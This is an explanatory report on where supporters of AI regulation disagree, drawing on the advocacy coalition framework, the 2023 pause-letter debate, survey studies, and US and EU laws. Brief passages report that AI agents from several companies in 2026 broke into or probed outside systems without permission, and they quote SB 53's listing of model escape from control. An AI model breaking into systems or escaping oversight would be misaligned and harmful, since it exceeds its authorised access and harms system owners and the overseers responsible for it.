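# Where supporters of AI regulation disagree, and which disputes can be settled by bargaining

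## Who supports AI regulation, and what kinds of belief hold an alliance together

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of binding legal rules that governments place on companies that develop AI systems and organisations that use them. The European Union adopted a single law for nearly all sectors in 2024. In the United States, Congress has legislated mostly on narrow matters, such as non-consensual intimate images, and the states have produced most of the new law. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and almost 150 of them became law, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Newspapers call all these bills "AI legislation", although one may deal with faked campaign videos, another with biased hiring software and a third with AI systems that escape human control.

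Supporters of AI regulation are the groups that want binding legal rules on AI, whatever their reason or preferred rule. They include organisations that fear a catastrophe, civil-rights and consumer groups, child-safety campaigners, trade unions, some conservatives and some AI companies. Many of them agree on little else. They disagree about which harms should come first, whether the law should address models or their uses, how much power officials should have over a new release, and whether Washington or the states should decide. Some of these disagreements are about numbers and deadlines, which legislators often compromise on. Others come from convictions that people rarely compromise on. Telling the two kinds apart requires some knowledge of the groups and of how political scientists classify beliefs.

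### The main groups

Catastrophic-risk groups worry mainly about mass-casualty misuse of AI, such as help with building a biological weapon, and about humans losing control of it. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces them to the Extropians, a mailing list of technology enthusiasts in the mid-1990s. One of its prominent voices, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible and only later came to think that nobody knew how to make it safe. His followers gathered on the web forum LessWrong. A second strand grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $530 million into work on risks from advanced AI. Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds.

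The organisations in this group ask for different things. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought this far too weak and called for a complete shutdown. The Center for AI Safety wants governments to rank the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed its one-sentence statement saying so. Encode, a youth-led group, has worked on state bills for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which laws usually define by the amount of computation used to train them.

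Present-harm groups are supporters mainly concerned with harm that is already occurring. The oldest of them in AI policy came out of research on fairness and bias in the mid-2010s. That research typically examines systems such as COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to offend again and that judges have used in sentencing. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, wants curbs on the power of the large technology companies. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a federation of American advocacy groups, gives priority to discrimination in hiring, lending, housing and policing. Consumer Reports mainly wants people to know when software has made a decision about them and to be able to contest it. Justen sees this camp merging into a broader left-leaning public that also objects to AI's use of water, energy and copyrighted work. He calls it "Bluesky AI", after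 the social network, and observes that its members tend to dislike AI products more than people who think AI might end the world do. Safety advocates typically like technology in general.

Child-safety campaigners have a narrower aim. Common Sense Media, which began by rating films and games for parents, and ParentsTogether Action push mainly for limits on what companion chatbots, programs that simulate a friend or partner, may do with minors. Curl and Rozenshtein treat psychological harm as a separate category, alongside disinformation, bias, privacy, economic harm and security threats.

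Unions want a say over AI at work. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asks for bargaining rights over new systems and human review of decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA wants consent and payment for digital copies of its members, and the Teamsters want a human operator to stay in heavy self-driving trucks. Fear of AI was one cause of the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. Legislators have met these demands only in some places. Tennessee's ELVIS Act extended artists' publicity rights to AI-generated voices, but Curl and Rozenshtein doubt that broader legislation on AI's economic effects will come soon.

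Among conservatives, Justen distinguishes a "Tech Right" around the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, which opposes regulation, from a populist base around Steve Bannon, which distrusts the large technology companies and worries about jobs, children, and family and religious life. The Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project share much of the populist outlook. Both put protecting children first and want states to keep the power to legislate for it.

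The companies have the most disputed place among the supporters. Seven senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 after a quarrel reportedly about safety. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025 and favours transparency requirements for the largest developers. OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and prefers one set of federal rules. Justen describes Anthropic as a flashpoint within the catastrophic-risk camp, where some see it as a hypocrite that speeds up the technology it warns about and others as a cautious competitor that can raise standards from inside the industry. Funding ties complicate the matter, because Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor to Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic.

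These labels describe what each group puts first, but the groups' concerns overlap more than the labels suggest. The catastrophic-risk camp grew well beyond its founders after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and Justen finds that its members also worry about job loss, child safety and the concentration of power. Curl and Rozenshtein stress that one practice can cause several harms at once. For example, a shop that uses AI to charge each customer a different price may invade privacy, raise costs and penalise a racial group.

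### Three levels of belief

The advocacy coalition framework is a theory of how rival alliances compete to shape policy in a particular field, usually over ten years or more. The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it in the 1980s, partly because they thought existing models overestimated how rational political actors are. They argued that people interpret events through their beliefs because they have limited time and attention, and that people remember losses better than gains. In a heated conflict, these tendencies produce what Sabatier called the "devil shift", in which people think their opponents are stronger and more wicked than they are.

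Weible and Nohrstedt, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, define an advocacy coalition by two tests. Its members share policy core beliefs, and they coordinate what they do to a more than trivial degree. Policy core beliefs are the middle one of three levels:

- **Deep core beliefs** are a person's most general values, which apply in every field and hardly ever change. How far people in general can be trusted with freedom is one example, and what the living owe to future generations is another.
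- **Policy core beliefs** are basic positions on one policy field, such as the view that AI companies should not be left to police themselves.
- **Secondary aspects** are the details of how a policy works: numbers, deadlines, budgets. Whether a company has three days or fifteen to report an accident is a secondary matter.

*Applying the advocacy coalition framework to wildlife management*, a study of policy on animal damage in Japan, gives a simpler example. Beliefs about the right relationship between humans and nature are deep core, a position on hunting is policy core, and the methods for carrying out the policy are secondary.

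The middle level, the policy core, holds an alliance together. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected allies to agree substantially on the policy core, to differ more on secondary aspects, and to give way on the secondary aspects first. Similar beliefs also make cooperation easier, since allies who see a problem the same way spend less effort agreeing on what to do about it. Allies may differ a good deal on deep core beliefs. In July 2025 Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opposed a proposal to penalise states that regulate AI, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, two of the most left-wing senators. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

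Sabatier's lists of what belongs to the policy core vary a little in length. Six matters on them bear on AI:

1. how serious the problem is and what causes it
2. whose welfare counts most
3. how to divide authority between the market and government
4. which level of government should act
5. which kinds of policy instrument deserve priority
6. how much say experts, elected officials and the public should have

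The second of these is purely a question of value. The others also involve factual claims, so evidence could in principle change people's answers. They include partly factual questions, such as what caused an accident and whether state agencies enforce a law better than federal ones.

Even users of the framework disagree about the fifth matter. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, which compares three new policy fields in Switzerland, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) class policy instruments as secondary aspects, from bans and moratoriums on fracking to measures against food waste. They also admit that the borders between the levels are hard to draw. The Japanese study classes instruments the same way. For AI, a workable approach is to separate the kind of instrument from its settings. Someone who thinks the state should license powerful technologies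 holds a view about the proper reach of government, but a choice between two licence fees involves no such view. Each of the main disputes among supporters then falls mostly under one of the six matters.

| Dispute | Policy-core matter | What supporters disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms should come first | Whose welfare counts most | People whom AI harms today, or everyone whom a catastrophe could kill |
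| Regulating models, uses or companies | What causes the problem | Whether danger comes from a model's abilities, from how people apply it or from how its maker behaves |
| Compute thresholds (amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply) | Kinds of instrument | Whether size is a fair proxy for danger; the number itself is a secondary aspect |
| Government power over a model's release | Market versus government | Who decides that a model is safe enough |
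| Open weights (model parameters that anyone may download, run and modify) | How serious the problem is | Whether misuse of open models is worse than dependence on a few companies |
| Federal preemption (federal law overriding state law on the same subject) | Level of government | Whether Congress or the states should set the rules |

The sixth matter has no row because it is part of other disputes, especially the one over whether technical evaluators, officials or juries should judge a developer's conduct. Several rows could also have a second entry. For instance, a group's view on open weights depends on its trust in government as well as on how bad it expects misuse to be.

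The supporters of AI regulation are a doubtful coalition by the first of Weible and Nohrstedt's tests. They agree on the third matter, that the market alone is not enough, but disagree on most of the others. It may be more accurate to speak of two or more coalitions with a common opponent. Ingold and colleagues offer a reason for this unsettled picture. In what they call a nascent policy field, the issue is new, few or no policies exist yet, and nobody is sure which level of government is responsible. They expect beliefs in such a field to be fluid and poorly connected, and they cite earlier work on "coalitions of convenience", in which a shared enemy, trust or money brings groups together as much as conviction does. In American AI policy, the fight over preemption shows that it is still unclear which level of government is responsible, but the condition that few or no policies exist fits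 less well every year. The EU has moved further from this early stage because it already has a general AI law.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021) offers a different account of what can join such groups. It proposed an "incompletely theorised agreement" between the two research communities then concerned with the near-term and long-term effects of AI. In such an agreement, the parties support the same measure without reconciling their reasons for it. The proposed areas of agreement included norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, and protection of public debate from manipulation. The idea is attractive when both sides want the same measure, and the Senate vote of 2025 looks much like an example. It helps less when they want different measures, or when one side's measure uses up the time and political capital that the other side needed.

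### What strain looks like

Disagreement inside an alliance is hard to measure, although it is easy to allege. Weible and Nohrstedt distinguish weak coordination, in which groups share information or adjust their own plans towards a shared goal, from strong coordination, in which they draw up plans and carry them out together. An alliance is under strain when its members coordinate less closely or stop coordinating, and outsiders can see this in four kinds of act.

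The mildest form of dissent is refusing to sign a joint statement. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two of their co-authors, all well-known researchers on bias in AI, issued a rival statement arguing that the letter distracted from harms already under way. A public counter-statement is better evidence of disagreement than a missing signature alone, since small organisations often lack the staff to review a text in time.

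Opposing an ally's bill puts more strain on an alliance. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft federal AI law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer advocates were unhappy with it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also objected, saying the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A group that objects to a bill because it does too little, rather than because it is harmful, may still support it in the end.

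Advertising against an ally is rarer. Leading the Future, a political committee with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from Andreessen's venture firm, ran advertisements against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored that state's law on frontier developers. OpenAI was calling for federal rules at the time. This counts as strain between allies only if OpenAI was an ally, and many present-harm groups never considered it one.

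Finally, members may leave an alliance. The framework's founders expected the line-up of allies and opponents on a major controversy to stay the same for a decade or so, but Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed results, with some studies finding stability and others defection. AI policy is too new for a fair test. Companies may be the most likely to leave, because the framework predicts that leaders of groups with a material interest have more freedom in the positions they take than leaders of groups that exist for a cause.

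### The laws and bills that recur

Eight measures come up again and again in these disputes. A number after "SB" identifies a bill that began in a state senate.

- **EU AI Act:** Regulation 2024/1689, in force since August 2024; *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites the regulation that amended it, 2026/1744, also known as the AI Omnibus.
- **California SB 1047:** a bill on frontier models that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.
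- **California SB 53:** its successor, which Newsom signed in September 2025; in force since January 2026.
- **New York RAISE Act:** a law on frontier developers that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, with effect from January 2027.
- **Illinois SB 315:** the Illinois measure on frontier developers.
- **Colorado's AI law:** SB 24-205, a law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state enacted in May 2024, postponed to June 2026, and has since repealed and replaced.
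- **Great American AI Act:** the 269-page federal draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026.
- **FRONTIER Act:** H.R. 9925, a narrower federal bill on the most advanced models. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, Trahan among them.

The two federal texts were competing for attention with dozens of others in September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, McDaniel (2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*) described lawmakers as more willing to regulate than before, but with no quick way to do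 it.

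## Which harms should come first

Because legislators have limited staff and few hearing days, catastrophic-risk groups and present-harm groups argue about which concern should come first. Few on either side think the other's concern is worthless. They mostly compete for the first bill, research money and public attention. Much of the vocabulary they use in this argument dates from ten weeks in the spring of 2023.

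### The exchange of spring 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter asked whether society should let machines spread propaganda and take over every job, and whether it should risk losing control of civilisation, though many readers took it for a warning about extinction. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with economic and political upheaval.

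The pause letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. Nine days later its listed authors, Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, published a reply, which Fox Business quoted at length in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021, but objected to its framing. They argued that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what AI systems can do and lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. They wanted the public to look instead at the companies, which in their view exploit people, centralise power and increase inequality. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of DAIR, the research institute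 Gebru founded, they asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Other critics were blunter. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accepted the need to think about long-term effects but complained that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen". The institute answered that it did care about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers.

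On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the world must also deal with the harm people already feel from AI, but the widely quoted statement mentions only extinction. The journal *Nature* soon ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to that editorial. Its central principle is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

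### The two arguments

The case for putting catastrophe first runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity, and the probability is not negligible.
2. A harm of that size outweighs present harms even after a large discount for its low probability.
3. Governments can correct a biased hiring system once they discover it. Nobody can correct an extinction, so the usual habit of regulating after the first accidents would fail.
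4. Precautions take years to build.
5. Lawmakers should therefore act on catastrophic risk first, before they have proof.

The second step rests on a calculation of expected deaths. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that the extinction debate often cites, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to outcomes such as human extinction. Five per cent of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, and even a chance of one in a thousand gives eight million. Critics can object that the result depends entirely on a probability that nobody can derive from past cases, and that the survey figure is only researchers' opinion. They can add that, by this method, a speculative harm could outrank any other if it had enough imagined victims. Defenders can answer that the argument from irreversibility needs no exact figure, and that states also guard against nuclear war without knowing how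 likely it is.

The case for putting present harms first has a different structure:

1. AI is already harming people, through unfair refusals of jobs and loans, fraud, and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Many of the victims have names.
2. Regulators know how to deal with much of this, because laws on discrimination, product safety and consumer fraud already exist.
3. Extinction scenarios are speculative, and nobody could check whether a rule had prevented one.
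4. Attention and money that go to such scenarios leave less for actual victims.
5. Talk of extinction also serves AI companies, since it makes their products look powerful and their executives look responsible.
6. Lawmakers should therefore deal with present harms first.

Critics mostly attack the claims about distraction and company interests, but the case for helping known victims does not depend on them. That case is still open to the objections that a remedy may fail even when the harm is certain, and that people tend to feel more for a named victim than for a thousand statistical ones. Present-harm groups can reply that a person wronged by a company's software has a claim against that company now, while possible future victims do not.

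Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers to both facts and values. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this has a negligible chance of happening in the foreseeable future. On values, the safety side tends to count everyone's welfare equally, including that of future generations, while the ethics side tends to give extra weight to people who already bear most of the burdens. Evidence may narrow the factual disagreement, but it can't settle how much extra weight the disadvantaged deserve. Bristow and colleagues also warn that this division into two camps is a stereotype, since the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people.

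Arguments about which harms should come first often mix four separate questions: whether catastrophic risk is real, whether attention to it takes attention from other harms, whether the same rules would reduce both, and who represents whom. For example, whether the risk is real doesn't determine whether it distracts lawmakers from other harms.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction claim as a series of causal steps, in which discussion of extinction increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more prominence and changes how people frame the dangers, and all this draws effort away from present harms. Each step is open to doubt. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment boom and the worry about extinction, in which case the worry did not cause the boom. The paper grants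 that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people who read about extinction worry less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group that read none. To keep the tone consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its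 impact would be.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
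|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

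Only the fall of 0.42 in May suggests distraction, but it just misses statistical significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public forget about bias and job losses.

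The experiments are much weaker evidence about lawmakers. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a committee chair has to choose which bill gets a hearing day. They also measured opinions just after one short reading, whereas the distraction claim is about years of lobbying, funding and press coverage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the result as a refutation of the whole claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

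Governments' record since 2023 only partly supports the claim. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as frontier models. The following month, at the British government's AI Safety Summit, three of the four discussions about risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth concerned effects on society. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, however, a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Foundations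 plan grants months ahead, so this too is modest evidence.

In the United States, legislation on present harms has had more success than legislation on future risks from AI. Congress has passed a law on non-consensual intimate images, while *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. In California, Governor Newsom signed 13 child online safety bills on a single day in September, when the news was full of warnings about losing control of AI. Legislators had drafted those bills before the September headlines, so the timing shows little about the headlines' effect. But such warnings had been prominent since 2023 and had not kept child safety bills from passing, though nobody can observe how many more would have passed without them.

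### Who speaks for whom

The charge that extinction talk serves companies has some basis. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and a company that warns of its product's immense power is also advertising it. Signing committed them to little, and OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, the California bill that would have turned such warnings into duties. But a company can profit from a warning that is true, and Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed.

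By 2026, opponents of regulation were making the same charge. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social media accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. He finds that industry insiders and political groups who want no regulation have been spreading the story. This is awkward for present-harm groups, because an argument they developed against company power now helps companies that want to stay unregulated.

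The two research communities keep somewhat apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these by keyword and then with a language model, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. By keyword, 44.6% belonged purely to safety, 45.9% purely to ethics and 9.5% to both. In their co-authorship network, which left out authors with only one paper, 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same field.

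Among the 4,564 authors in the co-author network, 51% had used keywords from both fields, which suggests that the two communities are not sealed off from each other. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few well-connected people hold the fields together, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and little from the divide. The distance between authors is stronger evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field could reach each other in five steps, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, so the separation is real but moderate. These figures cover only academic co-authors, and advocacy groups can sign a joint letter without having written a paper together.

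### How a bill ranks harms

In legislation the ranking appears in the definitions. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", and the law gives the phrase a narrow meaning. The model must be able to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

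- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or similar unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user

If a companion chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in a year, the total would be four times the threshold, but the definition would not cover them because each death is a separate incident and encouraging self-harm is not on the list. The definition also excludes software that wrongly rejects a million loan applicants, however much they lose. Even a serious break-in by AI agents may fall below the threshold if nobody is hurt and the repairs cost a few million dollars.

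Legislators have changed the numerical thresholds more easily than the list of harms. SB 1047 used a damage threshold of $500 million, and New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Such changes matter little to present-harm groups, because the list and the words "single incident" exclude their concerns. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to ten, for example, would still leave out discrimination. In the advocacy coalition framework, the threshold is a secondary aspect, and the choice of harms belongs to the policy core.

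Supporters of the narrow definition reasonably argue that it tells a handful of developers exactly what to test for, and that other laws already deal with discrimination, fraud and dangerous products. Present-harm groups answer that people can hardly use those laws if they never learn that software made the decision.

California has addressed different harms in separate laws. Lau and colleagues describe SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which requires companion-chatbot operators to keep crisis protocols, offer parental controls and undergo outside child-safety audits. SB 947 forbids employers to rely on AI alone when disciplining or dismissing workers. With separate bills, legislators don't have to rank harms within one definition, but each bill needs its own majority and signature. Newsom vetoed several union-backed bills, including one that would have restricted the replacement of mental health workers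 with AI.

Some rules can serve both camps. Lau and colleagues also list two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a certification scheme for independent AI evaluators and a register of auditors. An auditor of hiring software compares results for different groups of applicants, while an auditor of a frontier model may test whether it helps to make a pathogen. Both could follow the same rules on independence and reporting, but they would have few tests in common. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, reads SB 53 as a similar compromise, since its whistleblower protections and transparency duties appeal to both camps.

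Curbing some present harms may also reduce catastrophic risk. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom the pause letter cited, complained in 2023 about how it used her work. She had co-written *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which argues that existing AI can make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by affecting decisions on climate change or nuclear war. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their size to later work, so legislators cannot yet use it to judge how much a rule on misinformation would reduce catastrophic risk.

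### Broad or focused messages

Some members of the catastrophic-risk camp object to alliances with groups that campaign on chatbots, jobs or bias. They argue that officials already struggle to picture an AI system that could outmanoeuvre its makers and tend to imagine a better version of today's chatbots, a mistake that more stories about those chatbots would reinforce. They also believe that only drastic measures, such as an international halt to frontier development, would be enough, and that governments will accept such measures only if they understand the danger accurately. Finally, they fear that a coalition whose members use the same words for different aims could win and then enact the wrong rule.

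The reply is that few people outside the camp respond to its preferred message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so nobody could rate everything highly. Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues also want rules against the gravest risks, and they conclude that campaigners should build demand for regulation by starting from everyday concerns.

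Their test shows which messages people find compelling. The dispute, however, depends on whether someone who signs a petition because of a message about children will later support rules on frontier models, which the test didn't measure. That seems plausible for audits and reporting duties, which the same voter might want for chatbots. It seems much less likely for an international halt, because a parent worried about companion apps has no particular reason to want one. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

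The Future of Life Institute has campaigned both on a range of harms together and on superintelligence alone. In October 2023 it joined Encode, then called Encode Justice, in a letter proposing policies against both current and future harms. In September 2025 it called only for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, in a statement that more than 134,000 people have signed. In March 2026 it returned to a broad coalition with a declaration on jobs, dignity, liberty and concentrated power.

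### The child-safety cases and the incidents of 2026

The deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, did more to interest the public in regulation than the warnings of 2023. Both had confided in chatbots before they killed themselves, and their families sued the companies. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, and rose only when newspapers covered AI-related suicides in late August 2025. Searches are a crude measure of concern, but the contrast helps explain why some catastrophic-risk groups now talk about children.

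Since the summer of 2026, however, critics can no longer call every form of lost control speculative. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models where Mitchell had been chief ethics scientist during the 2023 exchange. By the end of September, Lau and colleagues note, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models broke into or probed outside systems without permission, including American and Australian government websites. But the incidents fall far short of threatening human survival, and a present-harm group can treat them as a familiar problem, a company failing to supervise a dangerous product.

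Officials who usually work on consumer protection began to use the language of catastrophic risk. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) reports that on 24 September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework on AI development. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) described their warnings as concerning national security and infrastructure. Other writers held to the older view. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, published a month later, Grossman (2026) sees AI's problems as widespread and multiplying, but thinks none involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

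On 16 September, Common Sense Media joined catastrophic-risk groups in a letter to Senate leaders. The signatories included binding standards for advanced AI in their minimum demands and listed further rules on children's chatbots among other measures that deserved attention. Many people in 2023 would have been surprised that child-safety groups accepted this order of priority.

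## Regulating models, uses or companies

A law against a particular harm has to make someone responsible for preventing it. Legislators can place the duty on whoever uses AI for certain purposes, on whoever builds a model with certain properties, or on AI companies above a certain size. Supporters of AI regulation disagree about this choice partly because they disagree about what makes AI dangerous.

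| Target | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | When it applies | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone uses AI for a listed purpose, such as hiring or lending | Mainly the organisation using the system (the "deployer") | From the first use | Criminal users, purposes nobody foresaw, harm before any use |
| Model | A model has a listed property, usually a large amount of training computation | The developer | Mostly during training and before release | The property may be a poor sign of danger, and much harm depends on what others do with the model |
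| Company | A developer's size or spending passes a limit | The whole company | Continuously, including work it never releases | Dangerous models from companies below the limit |

Suppose a retailer uses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants, and it ranks women below equally qualified men. The same model can find weaknesses in a hospital's computer network, and a criminal gang wants to use it for that.

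A use-based law on hiring would cover the retailer, which might have to check its rankings for bias, tell applicants about the software and let them appeal to a person. It is sensible to put these duties on the retailer because the fairness of a ranking depends on the job, the applicants and the retailer's instructions, none of which the model's developer knows in advance. Use-based law does little about the gang. Attacking a hospital is already a crime, but the police can act only if they find the attackers, and usually only after the attack.

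A model-based law could make the developer test the model's hacking ability and add safeguards before release, which might stop the gang. But those tests would not show that a retailer's rankings disadvantage women.

An entity-based law would also apply to the developer, but it could cover more of what the developer does, such as protecting the model from theft and supervising its own staff's use of it. It would not apply to the retailer or to a small firm that bought access to the model and resold it as recruitment software.

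### How the EU came to regulate both uses and models

The European Commission's original April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by purpose. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for a list of high-risk uses, including screening CVs. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because their developers had no single purpose in mind. A firm that turned one into recruitment software would have had to meet those requirements, even though it had not trained the model and could not inspect it.

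Civil-society groups wanted the law to cover the models too. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a policy brief with Gebru and others from DAIR, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere. They argued that developers introduce many of a model's flaws when they choose its training data, that businesses further down the chain cannot correct these flaws, and that developers should not be able to pass on responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for the same extension, with more emphasis on unpredictable abilities. DAIR had attacked the institute's pause letter two weeks before the brief appeared, and the two organisations still disagreed about extinction, but they wanted the same change to the law. In Europe, then, the dispute over regulating models or uses did not divide catastrophic-risk groups from present-harm groups.

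The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on the developers of what it called foundation models. In November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing such binding rules. They wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology to codes of conduct, initially without penalties. They also wanted to protect European developers trying to catch up with American ones. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany both lobbied against strict duties. The dispute nearly stopped the law from passing.

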